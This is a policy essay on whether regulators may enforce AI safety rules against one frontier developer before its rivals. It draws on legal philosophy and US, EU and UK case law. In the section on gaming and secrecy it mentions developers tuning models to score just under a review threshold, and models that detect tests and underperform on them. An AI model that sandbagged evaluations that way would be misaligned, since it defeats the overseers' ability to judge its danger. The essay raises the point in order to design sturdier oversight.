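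Prevention also matters to potential victims, whom the debate about punishment tends to leave out. Sunstein and Vermeule (2006), in *Is Capital Punishment Morally Required?*, argued that if executions deter murder, their arbitrariness is no reason to abolish them, because who gets murdered is even more arbitrary. Stichter finds little evidence that execution deters more than life imprisonment, so the argument may fail for the death penalty. It is easier to accept for containment, where sparing a developer an unequal burden can leave an equally arbitrary one on whoever its model happens to harm. Hugging Face, for example, had done nothing to deserve the July 2026 intrusion.

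Opponents of execution also point out that it is irrevocable. As Stichter explains, a state cannot give back years spent in prison, but it can release a wrongly convicted prisoner and pay compensation, and it can do neither for someone it has executed. A mistaken 45-day suspension under section 8 of the proposed FRONTIER Act would be more like imprisonment. The company might never recover its lead, but the government could lift the order early and Congress could compensate the company. A catastrophe that killed thousands of people would be irrevocable in the way execution is. Irrevocability therefore mostly favours enforcing AI rules, although it also gives officials a reason to be more careful when an order could destroy a company.

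Another of Nathanson's arguments applies better here. He wrote that if the legal system selects people arbitrarily, we can't be confident that those it selects deserve their punishment, and he complained that van den Haag had neglected this point. Similarly, an official who acts against firm A but ignores matching test results from firm B may have misjudged A's model, which is a good reason to examine the evidence again. But if A's model does turn out to be dangerous, the official has no further reason to hold back.

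### When the party is a company

A company differs from a convict in ways that help both sides. Avraham and Statman are mainly concerned with judges who treat someone as less than fully human, and nobody can wrong a company in quite that way, though an official can still act out of spite towards its owners or staff. The idea that guilt is personal fits companies badly, because a fine may fall on shareholders and employees who had no part in the offence. This is less of a problem for a safety order, which does not require anyone to be guilty.

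Competition makes a larger difference. Firm A may lose customers to B because B is free of the rule, while a murderer's sentence does not get longer when another murderer escapes punishment. So van den Haag's claim that other people's escape is irrelevant is wrong about the size of A's burden. A $1 million fine costs A the same whatever B does, but a 45-day halt costs A much more if B keeps working.

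That is a reason to keep such orders short and to deal with B quickly, but it gives A no right to run an unsafe model. A haulage company loses contracts while its lorries are in the workshop for new brakes, and it loses more if the inspector has not yet reached a rival whose brakes are just as bad. Few people would let the company run lorries with bad brakes to avoid those losses.

### Levelling down

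In a 1991 lecture, "Equality or Priority?", the philosopher Derek Parfit discussed a related problem for the view that equality has value apart from its effects on people. If inequality is bad in itself, then a world where some people can see and others are blind would become better in one respect if the sighted lost their sight, although nobody would gain. Parfit called this the levelling-down objection.

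Dropping a safety rule would save firm A money, but it would not benefit anyone the rule protects. People at risk from A's model would lose their protection, and people at risk from firm B's would be no safer. This is a strong objection to relaxing a duty not to endanger others. It is a weaker objection to relaxing a duty of restraint, since one firm's restraint may have been protecting hardly anyone.

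Levelling down may also fail to produce equality. Stichter points out that if a state replaced execution with life imprisonment, courts would still give some murderers lighter sentences for arbitrary reasons. The same complaint would then apply to life imprisonment, and a state that accepted it every time might have to keep reducing punishments until none were left. Similarly, an attorney general who reduced A's fine to a formal warning would still treat A worse than B, which would get no warning. No government catches every offender, so a general policy of levelling down would undo most law enforcement.

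A defender of equality can reply that fairness is not only about who benefits, and that a company targeted out of spite is owed something. Avraham and Statman would reduce a punishment influenced by contempt, though not necessarily to the level that luckier offenders received. Regulators of AI can reasonably separate the fine for past conduct from the duty to make the model safe. If an official had sued A out of spite, the state could reduce the fine and still require A to publish its plan and contain its models. A smaller fine might deter other firms less, but A's safeguards would stay in place.

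### Reform by steps

Legislatures rarely regulate a whole field at once. In *Williamson v. Lee Optical* (1955), a unanimous US Supreme Court upheld an Oklahoma law that stopped opticians from fitting or replacing lenses without a prescription. The law exempted shops that sold ready-made glasses, and the opticians had argued that this was unequal treatment. Justice William O. Douglas reasoned that a legislature may reform one step at a time, starting with whatever part of a problem it thinks most urgent, and may leave other parts alone.

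The practical argument for enforcing now is that few rules would ever take effect if each had to cover everyone first. If ten states each promised to regulate AI developers as soon as the other nine did, none would begin. No single legislature can bind every developer in the world, so requiring full coverage would give any government a permanent excuse not to act. Later lawmakers can also learn from an early rule by seeing what developers actually report and which definitions cause trouble.

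*Lee Optical* is much weaker as an argument about fairness. Douglas was deciding how far judges should defer to a legislature, and he acknowledged that the Oklahoma law might be wasteful. Critics have long suspected that the law's real purpose was to protect optometrists from competition. Americans still buy ready-made reading glasses without a prescription, so the law seems never to have been extended to the sellers of those glasses. Firm A can fairly ask whether the rules it faces will ever be extended to its competitors.

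A can take only partial reassurance from the record on AI so far. New York and Illinois followed California with their own laws within about nine months. But Illinois used California's revenue threshold for its audits, so they add to the duties of firms like A and don't apply to B. The FRONTIER Act has a lower revenue threshold and could cover B if B also met the spending test, but Congress has not passed the bill.

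Waiting to enforce the rule against company A would make lawmakers less likely to extend it to company B, which is still exempt. While the rule binds A, A has a commercial reason to campaign for B's inclusion. If regulators agreed to leave A alone until they could also act against B, A would benefit from B staying exempt for as long as possible, and the two companies could lobby together against any change. Even with enforcement now, lawmakers may stop at A, since public alarm may fade once the best-known company is under supervision and exempt companies will probably lobby to stay exempt.

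A legislature can reduce the danger by setting dates in the original law on which coverage widens unless lawmakers vote to stop it. Illinois's delay for newly large developers works somewhat like this. An expiry date for the whole rule would also put pressure on lawmakers, but if they did nothing, the rule would no longer bind any developer.

If the other developers are never regulated, a duty of restraint on a single firm becomes as hard to defend as keeping one boat in harbour while the others fish. A duty not to endanger can still be worth enforcing, because the firm's precautions still reduce the risk from its own models, unless the rule drives enough business to a more dangerous rival to outweigh that reduction. In the example of the two laboratories, suppose the careless one grows at the careful one's expense and the careless one's yearly risk of a serious escape doubles to 4 per cent.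 The combined risk would then be about 4.5 per cent, higher than before the rule.

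## The case for enforcing only by neutral, published criteria

Supporters of a third position accept that officials may apply a safety rule to firm A before firm B, but object if officials single out A for a reason they cannot or will not state. They want officials to base each enforcement decision on a criterion that would apply to any developer, and to publish it before they know which company will meet it. Suppose California's attorney general announces that his office will sue first over the models with the most users. If A has the most users, it can hardly claim favouritism. If the office sues A without explanation, outsiders cannot tell whether the reason was the number of users, a tip from a rival or a quarrel with A's chief executive.

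This remedy works best against selective enforcement and does little about an under-inclusive law such as SB 53.

### Fuller's requirements

In *The Morality of Law* (1964), the American legal philosopher Lon Fuller told the story of King Rex, who wants to be a great lawgiver and fails repeatedly. Some of his laws are retroactive, some contradict each other and some are impossible to obey. From these failures Fuller drew eight requirements, which Harmon (2025), in *Declaring Law*, lists in a short version by the philosopher David Luban. Four of them bear on unequal enforcement:

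- Generality: laws must take the form of general rules.
- Publicity: the government must publish its laws.
- Prospectivity: a law cannot make yesterday's lawful conduct unlawful.
- Congruence: officials must enforce the law as it is written.

Every court judgment names a particular party, so an order against one developer can still meet the requirement of generality, provided it applies a general rule. Selective enforcement is mainly a failure of congruence between the published rule and what officials do. If a rule covers five developers but officials only ever use it against one, the other four are in practice living under a different law.

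A philosophical paper, *The Rule of Law and Equality*, applies the requirement that law be general to officials' use of discretion. Officials violate this requirement when they draw distinctions they could not justify to everyone concerned, including the party who loses. An agency could justify enforcing a rule against firm A first on the grounds that A's model reached the most people, but not on the grounds that A had criticized the president.

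Fuller thought that judging people by secret or retroactive laws insulted their dignity as agents who can understand and follow rules. A company has no such dignity, but it can follow rules, and a developer that knows what will trigger an order can fix its model before release. Fuller also held that where no announced rule applies, a government should respect the expectations it has created (reprinted by the blogger DBx, 2021). If officials have let several developers release models with similar hacking skills, a sudden order against one of them violates such an expectation. Officials then have a good reason not to fine the company for the earlier release, though this hardly justifies leaving a dangerous model on sale.

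H. L. A. Hart replied that Fuller's requirements were only rules of efficiency, and that instructions for poisoning people could satisfy them too. Similarly, an AI regulator could publish a danger threshold so high that no model would ever reach it, and enforce it with perfect neutrality.

### Davis on choosing targets

Kenneth Culp Davis, an administrative lawyer at the University of Chicago, applied similar ideas to everyday enforcement in *Discretionary Justice* (1969). He thought the power to prosecute or not to prosecute stood out among the uncontrolled powers in American law, in a passage quoted by Silkenat (1971). Davis wrote that "the power to be lenient is the power to discriminate", because an official who is free to let anyone off can favor his friends.

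Davis wanted to abolish unnecessary discretion and to confine, structure and check the rest. Confining discretion mainly means making rules about what officials may decide. Structuring it means deciding openly, with published policies and reasons. Checking it means having someone else review the decision. An attorney general who followed this advice might limit lawsuits to breaches that hid a serious danger, publish an order of priority, explain every decision to sue or not to sue, and have a second official review each one.

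Davis did not want a rule for everything. Frank Remington, in a review also titled *Discretionary Justice*, took one of the book's main lessons to be that each kind of decision has a best point between fixed rules and complete discretion. The sociologist Albert Reiss, in a 1970 review with the same title, objected that Davis never explained how to find that point. Reiss also noted that rules create new discretion, and that officials can get round an open hearing by settling the matter in private beforehand. Published criteria plausibly reduce favouritism, but Davis offered almost no before-and-after evidence that his reforms made decisions fairer.

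### Jackson and the advertising trucks

U.S. Supreme Court Justice Robert Jackson gave a political reason for general rules in his concurrence in *Railway Express Agency, Inc. v. New York* (1949). New York City banned advertising on vehicles to reduce distraction in traffic, but let businesses advertise themselves on their own delivery trucks. Railway Express ran about 1,900 trucks in the city and sold advertising space on their sides. A magistrate fined it for carrying posters for Camel cigarettes and a circus, among others, although a cigarette dealer could have displayed the same Camel poster on his own truck.

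Jackson wrote that there is "no more effective practical guaranty against arbitrary and unreasonable government" than making officials impose on everyone what they would impose on a minority. Officials who can pick a few targets escape the political anger that a wider rule would provoke. He pointed out that a ban on all vehicle advertising would have angered New York's big newspapers, which used it extensively, so the city would have needed a much better justification. Similarly, an order to halt development at one AI laboratory angers only one powerful company. If the order also had to cover Google, Meta and OpenAI, officials would probably check their evidence more carefully.

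The drawback is that the newspapers could have defeated a good ban as easily as a bad one, and large AI developers lobbying together could do the same.

Jackson also thought a court does less damage by finding a rule unequal than by finding that the government may not regulate the conduct at all, because a city whose rule is found unequal can still pass a broader one. But until the city did so, Railway Express could have gone on displaying its posters.

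Jackson still voted to uphold the fine. He accepted that the two kinds of advertisement were equally distracting, but saw a real difference between advertising one's own business and selling the space for money. Justice Douglas, who wrote the main opinion and later *Lee Optical*, added that the city could restrict trucks without touching the bright displays in Times Square. Jackson's principle is therefore more useful as advice to lawmakers and officials than for predicting what a court will do for firm A.

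### Neutral selection in workplace inspections

American workplace inspectors have had to follow neutral criteria since the U.S. Supreme Court decided *Marshall v. Barlow's, Inc.* in 1978. In September 1975, an inspector from the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) visited an electrical and plumbing firm in Pocatello, Idaho. Its president, Bill Barlow, asked whether anyone had complained about the company. The inspector said no, and that the firm had come up in the agency's selection process. The inspector had no search warrant when Barlow asked for one, so Barlow refused to let him into the working areas.

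The Court ruled for Barlow five to three. Justice Byron White reasoned that inspections without warrants gave officials "almost unbridled discretion" over when and whom to search. But he allowed OSHA to get a warrant without evidence that a particular business had broken the rules, if the agency showed that it had chosen the business under a general plan. The plan had to be based on neutral sources, such as how many people worked in each industry in an area and how often the agency wanted to carry out inspections.

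OSHA already had such criteria, based on accident records and the number of workers exposed. But when it asked a lower court to order Barlow to admit the inspector, it did not describe its programme or explain why it covered his firm. Before a warrant could be issued, someone outside the agency would have had to check that the programme existed and that the inspector was following it.

In a later dispute, a federal court accepted a plan that selected manufacturers in categories with high rates of injuries causing lost workdays, according to a U.S. Department of Justice brief. A judge who dissented in a related case warned that a plan can be neutral on paper but not in practice, according to another Department of Justice brief. He wanted courts to be able to examine how the agency had drawn up and used its plan.

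*Barlow's* concerns privacy, and the Court did not consider fairness between competitors. OSHA also chooses among many workplaces, so it can rely on injury statistics and random selection. There are only a handful of frontier developers, so an official could easily write a neutral-sounding criterion that only one of them meets. This makes it especially important for an AI regulator to publish its criteria before it sees the test results.

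### What AI criteria might contain

The following terms are illustrative, and no government has adopted them. They assume a law that gives one agency power over every frontier developer, including firm B.

- **Capability trigger.** The agency reviews any model that, with its normal safeguards on, completes more than 30 per cent of simulated break-ins on a standard test.
- **Incident trigger.** If a model enters an outside computer system without permission, the agency opens an inquiry within ten days.
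- **Order of priority.** If several models qualify, the agency starts with the one that could do the most severe harm, then considers the number of users. It may not consider a developer's politics or its public criticism of officials.
- **Reasons.** Within a week of an order, the agency publishes the trigger, a summary of the evidence and a list of the comparable models it has examined. The developer sees the evidence and can answer it.
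- **Extension date.** Within 60 days, the agency issues an equivalent order for every other model that meets the trigger, or explains in public why it has not.

Suppose A's model completes 40 per cent of the break-ins and B's completes 35 per cent. The two models could do equally severe harm, but A has 50 million users and B has 2 million. The agency can test and restrict only one model at a time, so it starts with A. A bears the burden alone for up to 60 days, but it knows the reason and the time limit.

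If the agency then ignores B, A should be able to ask a court to make the agency decide, but the order against A should stay in force as long as A's model is above the threshold.

The incident inquiry should cover only the break-in and the safeguards that failed. A federal appeals court set a similar limit in 1994, holding that one employee's complaint could not justify a "wall-to-wall" inspection of a factory, according to LexPlug's *Trinity Industries, Inc. v. Occupational Safety and Health Review Commission Case Brief*. The right to answer the evidence goes beyond Fuller's list, which the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron argues needs a companion list of procedural requirements.

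An emergency may arise before any criteria exist. A strict version of this position would forbid officials to act in that case, leaving the public exposed because a regulator had been slow to write its policy. It seems better to let officials act, state their criterion within days and then apply it to other developers. Officials could tailor the criterion to the company they had already chosen, so someone independent should review it.

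### The argument applied to AI

Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar writing for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, made this argument about the June 2026 export directive to Anthropic in *Trump Administration Veers from the Rule of Law* (2026). He objected that the company, not the government, had disclosed the decision, that developers had no warning that officials would use export controls in this way, and that the controls may not legally apply to AI models. He also argued that like cases require like treatment, so if the restrictions were lawful and necessary, the administration should have been preparing letters to the other laboratories that offer models with advanced cyber capabilities.

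Frazier doubts that the restrictions were lawful, so he was not really asking for more letters. The government could have treated the companies alike either by sending more letters or by withdrawing the one it had sent. Which is right depends on how dangerous the models are and what the law allows, not on the principle that rules should be general. It also matters whether the models were alike, and Frazier gives no comparative test results.

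*Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Joseph Hoefer, 2026) shows why officials need to define in advance which cases count as alike. Under what Hoefer calls an incremental-risk approach, the government restricts a model only if the model adds materially to what an adversary can already do with other tools. Under a capability-based approach, it restricts any model with a dangerous capability, whatever else is available.

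Under the incremental approach, if two developers sell equally dangerous models, each can say that its own adds no danger because the other's is available, so the government restricts neither. The capability-based approach avoids this problem but could cover nearly every frontier model. Hoefer thinks there are serious arguments for both approaches. He notes that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, already tests frontier models before release, but that no published standard connects its findings to particular restrictions.

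In October 2026 the Cato Institute published a broader critique of the administration's powers over AI developers. It objected that officials had no fixed criteria or thresholds, did not have to publish their reasons and gave companies no means of appeal. It also cited a warning from Emil Michael, vice chair of the White House's "Super Intelligence Task Force", that the government would probably use export controls again against a company that did not "cooperate". Officials can stretch a criterion like cooperation to cover almost anything, and a company can be uncooperative without having a dangerous model.

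These commentators mostly want Congress to act. In *Trump's Anthropic Ban Is Lawless. Congress Must Respond with a Law*, Alan Raul (2026) argued that Congress, not the executive, should decide questions this important. Raul teaches AI governance at Harvard Law School and had signed a court brief supporting Anthropic in its dispute with the Pentagon. Frazier reports that Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe deployments under a statute, through a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

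An agency can publish its priorities under its existing powers, without waiting for Congress. Federal law exempts general statements of policy from the usual rulemaking procedure, as *Articulation of Agency Policies* (1971) explains. But a new administration could drop such a statement as easily as the old one issued it, which is a good reason to put the main criteria in a statute.

### Gaming, secrecy and small staffs

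If developers know that a review begins at 30 per cent, they may tune a model to score 29 per cent on the test without making it much safer. The agency can reduce this by publishing the threshold and the kind of test while keeping the individual tasks secret and changing them often. OSHA raised a similar worry in *Barlow's*, that employers would hide hazards while an inspector got a warrant. The Court replied that inspectors could get the warrant without telling the employer and then return unannounced. Companies can likewise know the rule without knowing when or how officials will check. A model that recognises tests and underperforms on them would be harder to deal with, but it would defeat an unpublished threshold too.

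Some evidence has to stay secret. An agency that published the exact method for defeating a model's safeguards would help attackers, and intelligence agencies may not want to reveal how they learned of a threat. Frazier accepts that governments often have to withhold information about enforcement. But they can usually still say what triggered the enforcement, show the company most of the evidence and let a judge with security clearance see the rest. Full secrecy also keeps rivals with the same weakness from learning that they need to fix it.

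Lack of staff is the most common excuse for selective enforcement, and often a fair one. Reiss observed that agencies with scarce resources, including the tax authority Davis admired, always choose among offenders. A published order of priority does not require more inspectors, and it would let a small agency begin with one company without claiming that the others were harmless.

Comparing models takes expertise, however, and Hoefer doubts that the agencies involved have enough to judge how much a new model adds to an adversary's options. An agency that can afford to test only A's model cannot tell whether B's is just as dangerous. Congress could require every frontier developer to pay for independent tests on the same terms, so the agency would have B's results by the time it decided whether to extend the order.

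## What courts require before unequal enforcement becomes a defence

### Orders against one of several competitors

The American precedent closest to firm A's request is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Moog Industries, Inc. v. Federal Trade Commission* (1958). Two makers of car parts, Moog and C. E. Niehoff, had charged competing customers different prices, which the Clayton Act forbids where it may harm competition. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered both to stop. Each asked to have its order postponed until its competitors were under similar orders. Moog predicted serious losses, and Niehoff said it would have to go out of business if it alone had to sell at a uniform price. One appeals court refused Moog's request. Another agreed that Niehoff had broken the law but postponed the order until the court chose to bring it into force.

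The justices sided with the FTC in both cases, holding that the agency decides whether to postpone an order and that a court may overrule it only for "a patent abuse of discretion". In their view, the FTC was best placed to judge which firms really compete, whether apparent violations are real, how much harm a delay would do and how to spend its limited budget. They also held that courts should not consider the point unless the company had first raised it with the agency, which Moog had not done.

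The FTC could still take the disadvantage into account. In the speech *Equitable Treatment of Competitors*, FTC Commissioner Tait (1960) assured businesses that the agency was "keenly aware" of what an order against one of many offenders might do to that firm.

The U.S. Supreme Court considered the limits of this discretion in *Federal Trade Commission v. Universal-Rundle Corp* (1967). Universal-Rundle, which made bathroom fixtures, gave a discount of about 10 per cent to customers who bought a full truckload. The FTC found this to be illegal price discrimination because some customers could not afford a truckload and had to compete with others who could. A month after the FTC's order, the company asked the agency to suspend it and investigate the whole industry.

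Universal-Rundle seemed to have a sympathetic case. Its main competitors gave truckload discounts of about 18 per cent. It had less than 6 per cent of the market, compared with 32 per cent for the leader, and had lost money for three years while its largest rivals made profits. An appeals court ordered the FTC to investigate the industry first, reasoning that otherwise "the giants in the field" would benefit instead of the public.

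The U.S. Supreme Court reversed that decision because Universal-Rundle's evidence had gaps. A truckload discount was illegal only if it hurt customers who competed with those receiving it, and the company had not shown that its rivals' discounts did so. Its forecast of ruin rested on the unsupported opinion of its marketing vice president. It had also given the FTC no information about its rivals during the four years the complaint was pending.

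The two decisions suggest that a firm asking for a stay would need at least the following:

- It has to ask the agency before it asks a court, and is better off doing so before the order is final.
- It has to show that particular rivals are breaking the same rule. Evidence that they do something similar is not enough.
- It needs accounts, contracts or statements from customers that show how much business it would lose because its rivals are free of the order.
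- It has to explain why a refusal to wait would be arbitrary, given the agency's budget and the harm that a delay could do.

Even a firm with all this evidence might lose. The Court said the FTC would not necessarily have to hold back enforcement even if every competitor were breaking the law in the same way. But it added that the agency has no "unbridled power to institute proceedings which will arbitrarily destroy one of many law violators". It did not explain what would count as arbitrary, or how close to destruction a firm must be for this limit to apply.

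A frontier developer might be able to show financial harm, especially if it is a small laboratory facing a halt to its only product. It would have more trouble proving that a rival's unreleased model breaks the same rule, since the evidence is on the rival's computers. An agency could also reply that delaying enforcement is riskier when the case involves a dangerous model than when it involves a discount on bathtubs. Neither decision helps a company whose rivals the law doesn't cover, as SB 53 doesn't cover firm B.

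### Selective prosecution

The US Constitution provides a separate basis for this defence. The Fourteenth Amendment forbids states to deny anyone "the equal protection of the laws", and courts hold the federal government to much the same standard. Companies can also rely on this protection.

In *Yick Wo v. Hopkins* (1886), the U.S. Supreme Court freed a Chinese laundry operator because San Francisco officials had applied a law that looked fair "with an evil eye and an unequal hand". The city allowed laundries in brick or stone buildings but required the supervisors' consent for laundries in wooden ones. Yick Wo had met all the fire and health requirements, but the supervisors refused him and 200 other Chinese applicants while letting 80 people who were not Chinese run laundries under similar conditions. A local court had fined him $10, with jail if he did not pay.

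Few later defendants have had such good evidence. San Francisco admitted the difference in treatment and gave no reason for it, and the Court regarded the laundries as harmless. A developer that has ignored a safety rule is in a weaker position even if the official who charged it was biased.

Later cases turned this principle into a series of steps:

1. The defendant identifies others who are similarly situated, meaning alike in every respect that matters to the decision to prosecute, and whom the government could have prosecuted but did not.
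2. It shows that the government chose between them on a forbidden ground, such as race, religion or the exercise of a constitutional right.
3. It shows that officials acted at least partly because of that ground. Knowing that a policy will fall more heavily on one group is not enough.
4. If it needs the government's files to prove its claim, it first has to produce some evidence of both the unequal effect and the improper purpose.

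*Wayte v. United States* (1985) shows how hard the purpose requirement is to meet. In 1980 the government ordered young men to register for a possible military draft. David Wayte refused and wrote to officials to say so. The government investigated only men who had reported themselves, as Wayte had, or been reported by others. When his case reached the lower courts, prosecutors had indicted 13 of the estimated 674,000 men who had not registered. All 13 were outspoken opponents of registration.

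The U.S. Supreme Court rejected his claim by seven votes to two. Officials had warned every man on their list and dropped the matter if he registered late. They had also left alone protesters who did not admit to breaking the law. The government knew that its policy would mostly catch vocal objectors, but the Court found no evidence that it had adopted the policy for that reason.

This works against a developer that reports its own accidents. In *Wayte*, the government defended its policy on the grounds that reports saved it a costly search, that offenders' letters were strong evidence of intent and that prosecuting well-known offenders deterred others. A regulator could give the same reasons for suing the company that published the most damaging test results. The Constitution doesn't seem to require credit for candour, so a developer that wants it will probably have to rely on the regulator's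 leniency policy.

In *United States v. Armstrong* (1996), black defendants charged with dealing crack cocaine in Los Angeles asked to see prosecutors' files. They showed that the defendant was black in all 24 crack cases that the federal public defender's office had closed in 1991. The U.S. Supreme Court held that this was not enough because they had not identified any comparators, meaning people of another race whom federal prosecutors could have charged but did not. It suggested that they could have looked for such people in state court records.

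In *United States v. Bass* (2002), the U.S. Supreme Court applied the same requirement to a defendant who relied on nationwide figures about death-penalty charges. The figures did not show how prosecutors had treated people whose cases resembled his.

Critics object that a defendant often needs the files to find comparators, but must identify comparators before seeing the files. There are so few frontier developers that everyone knows who the possible comparators are, but a developer still can't easily find out whether a competitor's model failed the same test. *Armstrong* left open whether a defendant needs a comparator when prosecutors have directly admitted a discriminatory purpose, which could matter if officials explain their motives in public.

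Courts do not forbid officials from targeting a developer because it leads the market or is easier to investigate. A developer's best constitutional claim is usually that officials punished it for something it said. Anthropic made such a claim in 2026 when it sued over how the Pentagon had treated it.

### A class of one

A company that cannot point to a forbidden ground may still argue that officials singled it out for no reason. The leading case on these "class of one" claims is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Village of Willowbrook v. Olech* (2000). Grace Olech and her husband asked their village in Illinois to connect their home to the water supply. The village required other owners to provide a 15-foot strip of land for access, but demanded 33 feet from the couple. It dropped the demand after three months. Olech sued, alleging that the village was retaliating for an earlier lawsuit she had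 won.

The Court let her claim go ahead. A person in her position has to show that officials intentionally treated her differently from others similarly situated, without a rational basis. She did not have to prove ill will. Justice Stephen Breyer agreed with the result only because she had also alleged it. He feared that without that requirement, anyone who suffered an ordinary planning mistake could bring a constitutional case.

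Araiza (2013), in *Flunking the Class-of-One*, notes that the decision was short and unanimous and that the U.S. Supreme Court seems to have thought it uncontroversial. The justices were more cautious eight years later in *Engquist v. Oregon Department of Agriculture* (2008). A food-standards specialist had lost her job, and a jury found that two colleagues had acted against her out of malice, but the Court ruled six to three that public employees cannot bring class-of-one claims against their employer.

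Chief Justice John Roberts explained the limit with a traffic example. An officer watches a busy road where many people are speeding and nothing distinguishes them. Because nobody could stop them all, the driver he stops has no equal-protection claim, even if the officer can't say why he chose that car. The driver would have a valid claim if the officer chose drivers by race or sex.

Roberts thought Olech's case was different because the village had a clear standard, 15 feet, and anyone could measure the departure from it. A frontier developer's claim could resemble either case. If a regulator approves every other model that scores below 30 per cent on a hacking test but refuses one that scored 25 per cent, its developer resembles Olech. If the regulator lacks the staff to pursue every developer that failed to publish a plan and starts with one, that developer resembles the driver.

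A company can therefore prove unequal treatment more easily against an agency that publishes precise criteria than against one that decides case by case and says little. This gives officials an incentive not to bind themselves to neutral rules, which is another reason to put the rules in a statute.

The Court did not need the speeding example to decide the case, and lower courts have disagreed about how far it reaches. In *Del Marcelle v. Brown County* (2012), a man complained that the police had ignored his reports about motorcycle gangs, and the full federal appeals court in Chicago could not agree on whether such a plaintiff must prove a bad motive. Even under the view more generous to plaintiffs, a regulator needs only some rational reason for the difference in treatment, and courts assess that reason with the same deference they gave the legislature in *Lee Optical*.

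### Like cases before the same agency

Unequal treatment is easier to challenge when an agency has made formal decisions about two similar products. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, a court can set aside a federal agency's decision if it is "arbitrary and capricious", and treating like cases differently without a good explanation usually meets that standard.

*Bracco Diagnostics, Inc. v. Shalala* (1997), a case in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, concerned contrast agents, liquids that doctors inject to make ultrasound images clearer. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) was reviewing one company's product as a medical device and its competitors' products as drugs. Different parts of the agency handled the two types of review and apparently applied very different standards of safety and effectiveness. The competitors sued when they believed the FDA was about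 to approve the device.

Judge Paul Friedman found it likely that the FDA had been "arbitrary and capricious", as BioCentury's *Prying into FDA decision-making* (1997) reported. He stopped the agency from reviewing any of these products until it had answered the competitors' petitions about the disparity, rather than ordering it to give everyone the easier route. Diagnostic Imaging's *FDA postpones EchoGen meeting* reported that the ruling also held up EchoGen, a product of one of the companies that had sued.

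The FDA responded that July by regulating all the products as drugs, according to Diagnostic Imaging's *FDA resolves ultrasound imbroglio, will regulate contrast agents as drugs*. The favoured company had been days or weeks from approval. Its rivals won equal treatment by slowing it down, but their own regulatory burden was no lighter.

Under a later ruling, however, an agency can't use equal treatment to override a distinction that Congress has written into the law. The FDA had told a company called Genus that its contrast agent was a drug because the agency had to regulate all contrast agents uniformly. A court disagreed in 2019. According to RAPS, a professional body for regulatory specialists, the court reasoned that this product, unlike the others, did not interact chemically with the body and so counted as a device. The law firm King & Spalding concluded that the FDA might now have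 to examine each agent separately. An appeals court upheld the ruling in 2021.

*Bracco* would help a developer if one office approved a rival's safeguards and rejected its own nearly identical ones. It would help much less if the office had never investigated the rival. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), prisoners on death row asked the FDA to act against the unapproved use of drugs in executions. The Supreme Court held that judges should presume they have no power to review an agency's refusal to enforce. So a developer usually can't get a court to make a federal agency pursue its rival. Congress has also exempted most decisions under its main export-control statute from review under the Administrative Procedure Act, although a company can still challenge them on constitutional grounds.

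### A statute that names one company

Congress sometimes singles out a company by name. A law of April 2024 named TikTok and its Chinese parent, ByteDance, and made it illegal to distribute or maintain TikTok in the United States from January 2025 unless ByteDance gave up control. The law also let the president designate other apps controlled by a foreign adversary, but only after public notice and a report to Congress, so TikTok had fewer procedural protections than any later target would.

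In *TikTok v. Garland* (2025), the Supreme Court unanimously rejected a free-speech challenge to the law. TikTok argued that Congress had singled it out while leaving alone other apps that could collect as much data. The Court accepted that singling out one speaker can be a warning sign. But it found that TikTok's size, its exposure to Chinese control and the amount of sensitive data it collected justified different treatment, and that a government need not deal with every part of a problem at once. It stressed that its decision was narrow and that a law aimed at another company would need its own examination.

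The Constitution also forbids bills of attainder, which are laws that punish a named person without a trial. The appeals court in TikTok's case held that the law was not a punishment. It had reached a similar conclusion in 2018 about a statute barring federal agencies from using software from Kaspersky, a Russian security company. In both cases the court asked whether the law had a protective purpose and whether the burden it imposed was proportionate to that purpose.

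A law naming one American AI developer would be harder to defend than the TikTok law. Congress could point to foreign control of TikTok, which its main American rivals did not share. If three laboratories sell models that are equally good at breaking into computers, lawmakers would have to explain what distinguishes the one they named. Even after the government won in court, President Trump repeatedly postponed enforcement of the TikTok law.

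### European and British courts

The Court of Justice of the European Union has largely rejected arguments like firm A's. In *Williams v Court of Auditors* (1985), an EU official challenged his job grade by comparing himself with colleagues. The Court held that equal treatment must be consistent with legality, so no one can rely on an unlawful act committed in someone else's favour. It applied similar reasoning to companies in the *Wood Pulp* cartel case of 1993, holding that a firm that has broken competition law cannot escape a penalty just because another firm was not fined.

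Under this rule, if the European Commission fined firm A for failing to assess a model's risks but overlooked the same failure by firm B, its mistake about B would not cancel A's fine. Unequal treatment can, however, reduce a fine. When it fined a cartel of flat glass makers, the Commission ignored the glass that some members had supplied to their own subsidiaries, which made the American company Guardian's part in the cartel look relatively larger. In 2014 the Court of Justice found this discriminatory and cut Guardian's fine from €148 million to €103.6 million.

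Size thresholds have also survived legal challenge. The EU's Digital Services Act places extra duties on online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, including yearly risk assessments and independent audits. Zalando, a German fashion retailer that sells its own stock alongside products from other sellers, objected when the European Commission designated it in 2023. It argued that only about 30 million people counted as users of the service for other sellers' products, while the Commission counted more than 83 million.

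The EU's General Court dismissed Zalando's case in September 2025. It held that the Commission could count all of Zalando's visitors because the company could not tell which of them had seen other sellers' products, and it rejected Zalando's argument about equal treatment. Two months later the court dismissed a challenge by Amazon, which claimed that online shops do not create the same risks as social networks. The court held that lawmakers could use the number of users as a guide to risk, because a shop with so many users can expose many people to illegal products. Both companies said they would appeal.

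These rulings would help a government defend a threshold such as California's, though revenue is less closely tied to danger than the number of people a service reaches. They also suggest that a company will have trouble disputing its own measurement if it hasn't kept the records to prove a better one.

In the UK, *R (Gallaher Group Ltd) v Competition and Markets Authority* (2018) arose from an investigation into tobacco prices. Gallaher, a cigarette maker, and Somerfield, a supermarket chain, admitted wrongdoing in exchange for lower fines and did not appeal. TM Retail, another retailer, made a similar deal, but it had asked the Office of Fair Trading what would happen if other companies appealed and won, and an official had said it would benefit too. When other companies won their appeals, the office repaid TM Retail's £2.7 million penalty. Gallaher, which had paid about £50 million, and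 Somerfield wanted their penalties repaid as well.

The UK Supreme Court unanimously refused. Lord Carnwath wrote that English administrative law has no free-standing principle of equal treatment, although inconsistency can be evidence that a decision is irrational. The office had a rational explanation for treating TM Retail differently, because it had given only TM Retail a mistaken assurance, and it did not have to repeat that expensive mistake with public money.

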